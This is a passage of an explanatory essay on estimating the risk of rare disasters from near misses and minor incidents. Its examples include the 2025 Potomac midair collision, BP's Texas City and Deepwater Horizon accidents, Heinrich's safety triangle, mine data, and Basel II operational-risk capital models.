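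These reports depend on someone noticing a problem and writing it down. Airlines therefore also use flight-data monitoring, in which they download data from aircraft recorders and search it for signs of trouble, such as a command from the collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. Radar records can show how close any two aircraft came, even if neither crew noticed.

### Scoring an accident that did not happen

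A simple count gives a minor lapse the same weight as a narrow escape. European authorities therefore score each event under a common scheme, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out.

The analyst starts with the worst accident that was likely to follow and picks a letter for the number of people it could have killed. X means more than 100, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19, I means one, and E means injuries only.

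The analyst then works through a list of barriers, each with a fixed weight:

- design and maintenance of equipment (5)
- planning before the flight (2)
- rules and procedures (3)
- people noticing the danger and acting (2)
- warning systems (3)
- late recovery (1)
- protections, which include luck (1)

An eighth barrier applies only to low-energy accidents, such as damage on the ground. The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the accident and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would still have worked. Halving the total and rounding up gives a barrier score, b. For an S event, the numerical risk value is

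500,000 × 10^(−b)

Suppose an airliner with 64 people on board comes close to a helicopter carrying three. A collision could kill 67, so the letter is S.

| What prevented the collision | Total weight | Score | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilots saw each other in good time, and a collision alarm would have worked if they had not | 7 | S4 | 50 |
| The alarm sounded and the airliner climbed | 5 | S3 | 500 |
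| The pilots saw each other in good time, but the alarm would not have worked | 4 | S2 | 5,000 |
| A pilot swerved at the last moment | 2 | S1 | 50,000 |
| Luck alone | 1 | S1 | 50,000 |

S1 and S2 are in the scheme's red, high-risk band. The value changes a hundredfold depending on whether the alarm would have worked, even when the pilots did the same thing, so the analyst has to know a lot about the equipment.

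The value is useful for ranking events, but it is not a probability, because its tenfold steps are a convention. A conditional core-damage probability, by contrast, is calculated from the failure rates of particular equipment. The scale is also of little use for studying the far tail of severity, because every accident that could kill more than 100 people gets the same letter.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

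On the evening of January 29, 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents.)

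The helicopter was following Route 4, an official helicopter route along the east bank of the Potomac with a 200-foot ceiling. The jet's approach to runway 33 crossed the river. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path. The gap would be smaller further out over the water, and the route had no defined edge. In the 13 months before the accident, 49 percent of the helicopter flights on that stretch exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

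Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB announced how often airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. ALXnow's *NTSB recommends permanent changes to DCA helicopter routes after fatal crash* (2025) reported two of the counts in the table. The final report added the 600-foot count and the exposure, 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024.

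| Lateral distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 per 62 operations |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 per 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 per 11,100 |

Many of these encounters may have been within the rules. Controllers near the airport often relied on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The radar counts don't show when pilots were doing this.

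### Who had the data

The FAA held the radar data but did not routinely combine the records to look for dangerous places. A national program that pools safety data from airlines and the FAA could also have used the records but did not actively monitor them. PSA took part in that program but could not see the radar-based distances. The Army did not take part and did not ask the FAA for data. The Army's own near-miss database had 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none of them near Reagan National.

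One measure that people did watch, the rate of collision-avoidance commands, was misleading. When a descending airliner is below 900 feet, its collision-avoidance system does not issue commands to climb or descend, because too many would be false alarms. The PSA crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision, but no command followed. The measure therefore left out conflicts at the low altitudes where jets crossed the helicopter route. Reagan National did not stand out, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and a rank of 114th among 257 airports.

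The FAA also had an automated system that flagged 874 encounters around the airport as risky between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision. Pilots filed about 18 voluntary reports a year of close calls with helicopters, out of more than 3,000 reports a year about the airport.

Some people had understood the danger without these statistics. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. This did not happen, and members recalled getting no explanation from senior managers. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for ground movements.

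The NTSB's official probable cause included the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy made a similar point about the data in WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route along Potomac* (2025): "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed."

The warning is easier to see now than it was in 2024. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so an analyst who found 15,214 encounters could not easily have told whether that was unusual for a busy airport. The NTSB has recommended creating a standard definition and a public database of encounters.

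### What it would take to predict a collision

An analyst with these counts at the end of 2024 could have used the rule of three to estimate the rate of collisions. There had been none in the 39 months, so the upper bound would have been about 0.92 a year.

Including the near misses doesn't lower this bound. With no collisions in 15,214 encounters, the upper bound is about one collision per 5,070 encounters. At about 4,680 encounters a year, that is again 0.92 collisions a year. The number of encounters cancels out, so the bound would be the same with only the 85 closest encounters, or with more near misses in the same period. A longer period without a collision would lower it. To learn more from the near misses, the analyst needs another way to estimate how likely an encounter is to become a collision.

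One possibility is to extrapolate from the distances, assuming that two aircraft collide if their centres come within 60 feet laterally and 20 feet vertically. Reducing the lateral limit about tenfold, from 6,076 feet to 600, cut the number of encounters 72-fold, from 15,214 to 210. If another tenfold reduction has the same effect, about three encounters in 39 months would be within 60 feet laterally and 400 feet vertically.

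The analyst then has to guess what share of those three would also be within 20 feet vertically. If vertical distances are spread evenly between 0 and 400 feet, the share is one in 20, which implies a collision about every 22 years.

But the distances do not appear to have been evenly spread. Interpolating between the two counts that used a 400-foot vertical limit gives about 1,140 encounters within 1,500 feet laterally and 400 feet vertically. Only 85 were within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically, so halving the vertical limit cut the count about 13-fold.

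| Assumption about vertical distance | Expected time between collisions |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 400 feet | 22 years |
| 13 times fewer encounters below 200 feet, evenly spread there | 150 years |
| 13 times fewer encounters with every further halving | 85,000 years |

The vertical assumption is the weakest. Procedures and pilots watching for each other keep aircraft vertically separated, and a collision happens when both fail. Ordinary encounters, in which at least one of them worked, are poor evidence of how often both fail. The counts also pool different approaches. Only about 7 percent of the aircraft landing towards the north used runway 33, so most of the encounters probably happened where the normal paths were further apart.

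A better estimate would count only the encounters on the approach to runway 33 and combine that count with the chance that pilots fail to see each other at night. Nuclear analysts make similar estimates with event trees, but nobody had a reliable failure rate for visual separation under those conditions.

However, the FAA could have seen that the route was dangerous without a collision rate. When the NTSB called the risk "intolerable" in March 2025, its main evidence was the 75-foot gap, which anyone with the charts could have calculated before the accident. The FAA could have used the encounter counts to decide which airport to examine first.

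### Whether near-miss reports made flying safer

Aviation offers the strongest case for studying near misses. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen for decades while reporting has grown. The American data-pooling program, for example, went from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. But these two trends alone can't show how much of the improvement came from near misses, because over the same decades airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators and collision alarms, and investigators learned a great deal from crashes.

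Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley looked for more direct evidence in American airline data from 1990 to 2007. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines did learn from near misses, but only from kinds of event already known to have caused accidents. This suggests that precursor work contributed to the fall, mainly by reducing familiar kinds of accident. The finding is less encouraging about dangers that have not yet caused one.

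The Washington collision shows that familiarity with a type of accident may not be enough to prevent it either. Midair collisions had already killed many people, and the FAA had a reporting system specifically for near midair collisions.

Near misses can also be hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance at four airports, during which no aircraft collided on the taxiways. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 5 times in 16,433 interactions at Memphis and 8 times in 148,883 at John F. Kennedy in New York. The rate at Memphis was nearly six times as high. Madsen and colleagues ask whether more close calls at an airport indicate greater danger or more skill at keeping aircraft close together.

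### Learning the wrong lesson from an escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

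In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students run a simulated vehicle day by day, with payoffs that depended on the results. Everyone saw the same information about how likely the wheels were to fail, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and took more risks than the other.

Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern in decisions about floods and hurricanes. People who had escaped damage by chance, including risk experts, chose less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate.

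It can be reasonable to feel somewhat safer after an escape. Suppose someone thinks the chance that a storm will destroy their house is equally likely to be 10 percent or 50 percent, so their average estimate is 30 percent. If the house survives one storm, that estimate should fall to about 24 percent, because survival is more likely if the true chance is 10 percent. But when people already know the chance of failure, as in the vehicle experiment, a lucky escape gives them no reason to think it is lower.

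In a later paper quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

The NTSB found that a "make it work" attitude had become routine in the Reagan National tower, where controllers handled heavy traffic day after day without a collision. Yet controllers from the same tower took the 2013 near miss as a warning and tried to get the route moved, but they lacked the authority to move it themselves.

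## Industrial plants: why few injuries did not mean low disaster risk

Two aircraft that pass too close have clearly come part of the way to a collision. Factories, refineries and oil rigs have mostly counted worker injuries rather than near misses like this, and for decades many safety managers believed that if the injury rate was falling, so was the risk of disaster.

### Heinrich's triangle

The belief owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) reports that Heinrich analysed about 50,000 incidents. He concluded that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

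They inferred that a factory that halves its small accidents will also halve its major ones. This is true only if the ratio of small to major accidents stays fixed and both kinds have the same causes. The idea is attractive because a factory may go years without a death but has small accidents to count every month.

Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, note that researchers have no access to Heinrich's data, so nobody can check his original ratio. Researchers also don't know whether the data came from one company or a whole industry. This matters because data that combined warehouses with many sprains and quarries with a few fatal rockfalls would also produce a ratio, but preventing the sprains would not prevent the deaths.

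Heinrich also blamed 88 percent of accidents on unsafe acts by workers. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety specialist Fred Manuele objects that this figure leads companies to correct workers instead of the system they operate. In 2001, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, attributed 90 percent of the site's injuries to unsafe acts.

### Texas City, 2005

On March 23, 2005, contractors at that refinery returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record (Insurance Journal, 2012). Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

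According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), operators restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. Shortly before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a 1950s design with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud that ignited. Everyone who died was in or near the trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

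The refinery was doing well by the measure BP watched most closely, the injury rate. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" rate to a senior executive. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus formula for 2003–2004. Three workers died at the site in 2004, but BP counted a death the same as an injury when calculating the rate.

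The equipment records looked much worse. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that leaks and other losses of containment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The site had 1,788 overdue equipment inspections in 2004, more than in 2003 but fewer than in 2002.

The most relevant events had happened in the same unit, whose blowdown stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Staff recorded five of these as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, liquid in the tower rose above the range of the level instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. When BP assessed the site's 80 greatest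 accident risks in 2003, it left out both the unit and the blowdown drums, although an environmental assessment had ranked releases from the drums second on its own list.

Some people at the refinery understood the danger. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". It also warned that staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences, so the recorded injury rate may have been too low. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP executives had considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved.

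After three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had already written in 2004 that days away from work were a poor indicator of the risk of a major accident. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which oversees American workplaces, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. The Board concluded that this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes.

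### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, executives from BP and the drilling company Transocean flew to the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time incidents, meaning injuries that keep someone off work. That same day, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that 11 people died and 17 were injured.

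Drillers use heavy fluid and cement to keep oil and gas out of a well until they are ready to extract them. If some gets in anyway, which they call a kick, the crew has to notice quickly and close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well. On April 20 the cement failed, the crew noticed the kick too late, and the blowout preventer did not seal the well.

The same rig had a kick on March 8, and the crew was slow to respond to the signs. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said in a presentation on the accident that BP investigated that kick only as a geological problem, to reduce lost drilling time. The board found that Transocean had made no changes in response. In December 2009, oil and gas had also flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea (Los Angeles Times, *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, 2012). Transocean wrote an advisory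 about that incident but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon crew.

None of this affected the injury record that the executives had come to praise. The record was still worth having, since fewer people had been hurt in falls and by dropped objects, but it contained very little information about whether the crew could control the well.

### How injuries can fall while the danger grows

Slips and falls depend on things like footing, tools and protective clothing. A refinery explosion requires flammable material to escape from equipment, which depends on things like corrosion, instruments and valves. A safety campaign can improve footing and clothing without affecting corrosion or valves.

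Suppose a plant has 100 injuries a year, 98 from ordinary hazards such as falls and two from leaks that could also lead to an explosion. A safety campaign halves the first group to 49, while poor maintenance doubles the second to four. Total injuries fall by almost half, to 53, even though the hazard that could destroy the plant has doubled. A longer record of total injuries would not help estimate the risk of an explosion, because nearly all of them come from hazards that don't cause explosions.

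The injury rate at Texas City improved while leaks increased, under the same managers and the same budget cuts, although both kinds of accident may share causes such as fatigue or a careless culture. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, which could make someone fall down a staircase as well as overfill a tower. Incentives may have contributed to the difference between the two trends. In 2003 BP removed the completion of process-safety tasks from the bonus formula, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

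### What the mines show

The best evidence for Heinrich's triangle comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 of them from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which one additional incident multiplies the odds of a death at that mine the following year.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
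|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each of the four kinds of incident predicted deaths on its own. Much of this was due to mine size, since a mine with more workers has more of every kind of accident. After adjustment for size, only the most and least serious kinds still predicted deaths.

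The near misses may have predicted deaths better than many injuries did because most of them could easily have killed someone. About 75 percent of the 22,140 events without an injury were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face. Yorio and Moore speculate that such events share more causes with fatal accidents than the middle categories do.

The triangle also depends on how severity is measured. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted, the pattern was clearer. Compared with mines that lost none, those that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a year with a death, after adjusting for hours worked. Those that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and those that lost fewer showed no significant difference.

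None of this gives a fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury, but odds ratios multiply, so the number should be about 25 using the unadjusted figures and about 16 using the adjusted ones. They conclude that managers who reduce small incidents should expect fewer deaths, but by "an unknown proportion". That goes a little beyond the data, which show that small incidents and deaths occur together but not that reducing one reduces the other.

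The study also can't test whether small incidents predict disasters, because it counts a year with any deaths as one fatal year, partly to stop a single catastrophe from dominating the results. For the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, 2010, when an explosion killed 29 people, would count the same as a year in which one miner died.

Nuclear plants offer a more relevant test because their databases record equipment and procedural failures as well as injuries. Simic and colleagues (2022), in *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants*, compared groups of more and less serious events from six databases. They found a correlation, but it varied between databases and was weaker than people might expect. They left the causes for later work. If the correlation is this uneven even among nuclear events, counting minor events is a poor substitute for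 examining how close each one came to an accident, which the American precursor program does.

### Counting leaks, alarms and overdue repairs

After Texas City, both investigations called for separate indicators of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard set of indicators in four tiers. Much of what had gone wrong at Texas City fits into these tiers.

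| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A furnace pipe that burst in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Some of the 607 leaks in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety barriers | Start-ups in which the tower filled too high |
| 4 | Weaknesses in maintenance and management | 1,788 overdue inspections |

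Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which count failures that have already released something. Tiers 3 and 4 are closer to leading indicators, which are meant to reveal a weakness before a release. Like the lower levels of Heinrich's triangle, the lower tiers provide far more data, but every tier concerns the equipment and procedures that keep dangerous material contained.

These indicators are still easy to misread. In 2004 BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, had 881 overdue piping inspections if one counted whole piping systems, but 60,030 if one counted each point where inspectors measure pipe thickness. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants found many. The panel also warned that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date.

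There is little direct evidence on how well the tiers predict disasters, and it would be very hard to get. Suppose half of all plants score badly on an indicator and have twice the disaster rate of the rest. A study would need about 70 disasters to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If plants average one disaster per 1,000 years of operation, 500 plants would take 140 years to have that many. Researchers can more easily test whether Tier 3 events predict Tier 1 releases, but to apply the result to disasters, they have to assume that the worst releases develop in the same way as ordinary ones.

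### Do the small events pass through the same failed barriers?

Without that evidence, the reason for using a particular count has to come from how accidents happen. A practical test is to list the barriers that must fail before a disaster, then check which ones failed in each kind of small event.

| Small event | What failed | Would the same failure contribute to a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| A refinery worker slips on a staircase | Footing | No, an explosion doesn't depend on it |
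| The tower overfills during a start-up | Control of the liquid level | Yes, this began the Texas City accident |
| A drilling crew reacts late to a kick | Monitoring of the well | Yes, this happened again at Macondo |
| Rock falls in an empty part of a mine | Roof support | Yes, if people are underneath next time |

A small event that passes the test is evidence only about the barriers it reached. The earlier start-ups at Texas City showed that operators often let the tower fill too high, which was reason enough to fix the instruments and replace the blowdown drum. But they could not show how many people an explosion would kill, because that depended on where BP put the trailers.

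## Bank operational losses: when regulators required the extrapolation

In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed on the rules known as Basel II. Under these rules, large banks took on a calculation very similar to estimating the size of a once-in-1,000-years refinery explosion from five years of incident reports, which refineries never had to do. The aim was to decide how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) a bank should hold against operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. These losses include fraud, computer breakdowns and lawsuits, but not bad loans.

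A bank could set the capital it held against operational risk with a simple formula, such as 15 percent of its average gross income over three years. With its supervisor's approval, it could instead use its own model, an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach. The model had to estimate the total annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, note that a model was expected to give a lower figure than the formula, which gave banks a good reason to build one. Major Australian banks each held roughly A$2 billion against operational risk in 2012.

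### From five years of losses to a 1-in-1,000 year

Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they started. Most then fitted one distribution to the number of losses per year, often a Poisson distribution, and another to the size of each loss. A computer drew a number of losses for an imaginary year, drew a size for each and added them up. The bank repeated this for a million imaginary years and took the 1,000th-largest total as its estimate.

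The number of losses is fairly easy to estimate, but it is a poor guide to how much money banks lose. In a 2004 survey of 23 American banks, fraud by outsiders accounted for 39 percent of the losses above $10,000 but only 5 percent of the money lost. Failings in how banks treated clients or ran their business, which often end in lawsuits, accounted for 9 percent of the losses and 80 percent of the money. One combination of loss type and business line accounted for 0.4 percent of the losses and 67 percent of the money.

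Shevchenko and Peters calculate how much data a bank would need to estimate its losses in a 1-in-1,000 year directly from its own record. A bank with ten losses a year that follow a fairly ordinary lognormal distribution would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of data, to get within 10 percent.

### The peaks-over-threshold method

A bank therefore had to extend a curve far beyond its data, and it needed some reason to prefer one curve to another. The peaks-over-threshold method provides a reason. The analyst picks a high threshold u and looks only at the excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed u. The method fits them with a generalised Pareto distribution, the curve that Reich and Porter used for terrorist attacks:

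P(X − u > y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is an amount of money and sets the size of a typical excess. The shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail index α is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is zero, the curve is exponential, and when ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. If β equals ξu, the formula is exactly the simple power law.

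The justification is a theorem that Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution, and Chen and Wang note that no other non-trivial limit is possible. The theorem is a counterpart for extremes of the result that averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve.

It requires that the distribution of the largest of n losses, suitably rescaled, approach a fixed distribution as n grows. Nearly every textbook distribution meets this condition. For ξ above zero, the condition amounts to the broad definition of a power law that Voitalov and colleagues used for networks, and no finite sample can confirm that it holds. The usual way of fitting the curve also assumes that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

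The theorem also describes a limit, without specifying how high the threshold must be to get close to it. For a lognormal, the effective ξ approaches its limit of zero extremely slowly. For the lognormal in Shevchenko and Peters' example (σ = 2), it is still about 0.6 among the top 1 percent of losses and 0.45 among the top 0.01 percent. A bank could fit its data well with ξ = 0.6 and still greatly overestimate losses further out in the tail.

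Analysts often keep the top 5 or 10 percent of losses, or plot the average excess against the threshold and look for where the line becomes straight. Chen and Wang point out that this plot doesn't work when the mean is infinite, because the average excess doesn't exist.

### A small change in the shape parameter

Suppose a business line has one loss a year above €400,000 on average, and β is €774,000. With a tail this heavy, a single loss usually accounts for nearly all of a terrible year, so a short formula can replace the simulation:

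1-in-1,000 yearly loss ≈ u + (β/ξ) × [(1,000λ)^ξ − 1]

Here λ is the average number of losses above the threshold each year, in this case 1.

| Shape ξ | Tail index α | Median loss above the threshold | 1-in-1,000 yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | €1.1 million | €240 million |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | €1.2 million | €770 million |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | €1.2 million | €2.6 billion |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | €1.3 million | €8.8 billion |

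Each increase of 0.2 more than triples the required capital, while the losses that the bank normally sees hardly change. (In a real fit, β would fall by about a tenth with each step, which offsets only a little of the increase.)

The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. Even with 42 such losses, the standard error is more than 0.3, which is larger than a step in the table. This bank would have only about five such losses after five years.

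On average, these errors make the capital figure too high. If the true ξ is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the average capital figure is about €1.4 billion, nearly double the correct €770 million.

### Moscadelli's infinite means

The Basel Committee had collected much more data than any single bank had. Moscadelli's 2004 paper *The modelling of operational risk* analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported in a 2002 survey. He pooled the losses within each of eight business lines and compared conventional insurance distributions with the peaks-over-threshold method, which described the largest losses well.

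*Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) lists many of the results. The estimated ξ was above 1 in six of the eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, and agency services. The highest was 1.39, for commercial banking. Retail brokerage was just below 1, at 0.98.

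| Business line | Losses | Losses above the threshold | Shape ξ | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 423 | 42 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Trading and sales | 5,132 | 512 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| Payment and settlement | 1,852 | 187 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Asset management | 1,109 | 107 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

If the mean loss is infinite in one business line, it is infinite for the whole bank. But it's less clear how many lines have an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb report that ξ was significantly above 1 in three lines, whereas Chen and Wang report two. By the standard-error formula above, the margin for corporate finance is 0.34 either way, so the estimate of 1.19 from 42 losses can't be distinguished from 1. The evidence is stronger for trading and sales, where the margin is about 0.10.

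A bank can't lose more than it is worth, so Cirillo and Taleb apply the method they used for wars, with the bank's value as the ceiling instead of the world's population. With a ceiling of €100 billion, the average of the worst 1 percent of corporate finance losses is about €190 million. Halving the ceiling lowers that average to €166 million, but the loss that marks the start of the worst 1 percent stays at €9.7 million. The ceiling therefore strongly affects averages but has very little effect on a percentile well below it, which is the kind of measure Basel II required.

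### How mixed data can produce an infinite mean

In *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (2006), Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin pointed out that if the mean loss really is infinite, a single loss can use up all of a bank's capital, however carefully the bank calculated how much to hold. They also questioned applying extreme value theory to operational loss data without examining how the data arose, since a mixture of different kinds of loss can look like an infinite-mean power law.

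Suppose, for example, that a survey pools losses from four groups of banks. The smallest banks have 10,000 losses that average €10,000. The next group has 1,000 that average €100,000, the third has 100 that average €1 million, and the largest banks have ten that average €10 million. Within each group, loss sizes follow an exponential distribution, so no group has a heavy tail.

| Severity | Expected number of losses above it |
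|---|---|
| €30,000 | 1,346 |
| €300,000 | 134 |
| €3 million | 12 |
| €30 million | 0.5 |

From €30,000 to €3 million, losses become about ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in severity, as they would under a power law with α = 1. An analyst who extended that pattern to larger losses would conclude that the mean was infinite, although the true mean is €36,000. The frequency falls faster above €3 million, but hardly any losses are large enough to reveal this.

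Moscadelli's data came from 89 banks, so this worry is reasonable. It doesn't show that his heavy tails were an artefact, because a real heavy tail would look the same over this range. A pooled curve may also describe the whole industry's losses fairly well, but it is a poor basis for setting one bank's capital if that bank resembles only one of the groups.

### One trader, €4.9 billion

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel. To see how such a loss affects a model, suppose a bank has recorded 50 losses above €1 million in five years, and Hill's estimator, the formula used earlier for terrorist attacks, gives a tail index of 1.25. On that estimate, the bank should expect a loss of at least €1.6 billion about once in 1,000 years, and one of at least €4.9 billion about once in 4,100 years.

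When the loss happens, it becomes the 51st in the record. The tail index falls to 1.05 and the 1-in-1,000 yearly loss rises to more than €6 billion. The required capital quadruples, even though the bank's controls may be no worse than they were the day before. The new estimate isn't clearly better than the old one, since it depends so heavily on one event.

Lawsuits cause the same problem more slowly. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) note that most of the litigation from the 2007–08 financial crisis was not settled until 2012 or 2013. Banks usually set money aside only a few weeks before a settlement, partly to keep the other side from learning how much they expect to pay. A bank could therefore know that a huge loss was coming while its five-year record did not include it.

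### Why the Committee withdrew the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing the modelled approach. The Committee said that the models were too complex and that banks built them in too many different ways. The resulting capital figures were hard to compare, which had reduced confidence in capital ratios generally. Bill Coen, the Committee's secretary general, had already told Risk.net, in *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, that views on the approach "largely converge".

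The difficulty of estimating the 1-in-1,000 loss explains much of the lack of comparability, though the Committee did not say that the loss was impossible to estimate. If a difference of 0.2 in ξ triples the result, two competent teams with similar data can easily report very different figures, and each bank has an incentive to choose the lower one.

The old income formulas had not worked well either. The Committee had found in 2014 that the capital they required had stayed level or fallen, although operational losses had become more frequent and severe during and after the crisis.

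The final rules, from December 2017, replaced all the earlier methods with one formula:

capital = B × ln[e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8]

B is 12 to 18 percent of a measure of the bank's income, with higher rates for larger banks. L is 15 times the bank's average yearly loss over the past ten years. When L equals B, the capital is B.

Suppose B is €1.47 billion and the bank loses an average of €98 million a year, so that L is also €1.47 billion. A single loss of €4.9 billion raises the ten-year average sixfold, but the logarithm limits the increase in required capital to 78 percent, bringing it to about €2.6 billion. National regulators can also leave past losses out of the calculation. Risk Management Magazine (2025) describes the European Union's version, in which required capital equals B, so the loss would not raise the bank's requirement.

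### The case for keeping the models

Peters and colleagues wanted to standardise the models instead of scrapping them, and they report that many practitioners in Australia, Europe and the United States agreed. They simulated 1,000 years of losses under the formula proposed in 2016, which gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million. A bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next even when the underlying risk was unchanged.

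This is a fair criticism of that proposal, but not a strong argument for the models, because the result of a model refitted to the same losses would also jump. The final formula is steadier because it dropped the extra weights. Risk.net's *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger* reports that some practitioners were dismayed instead by the Committee's retreat from a formula that responded to risk.

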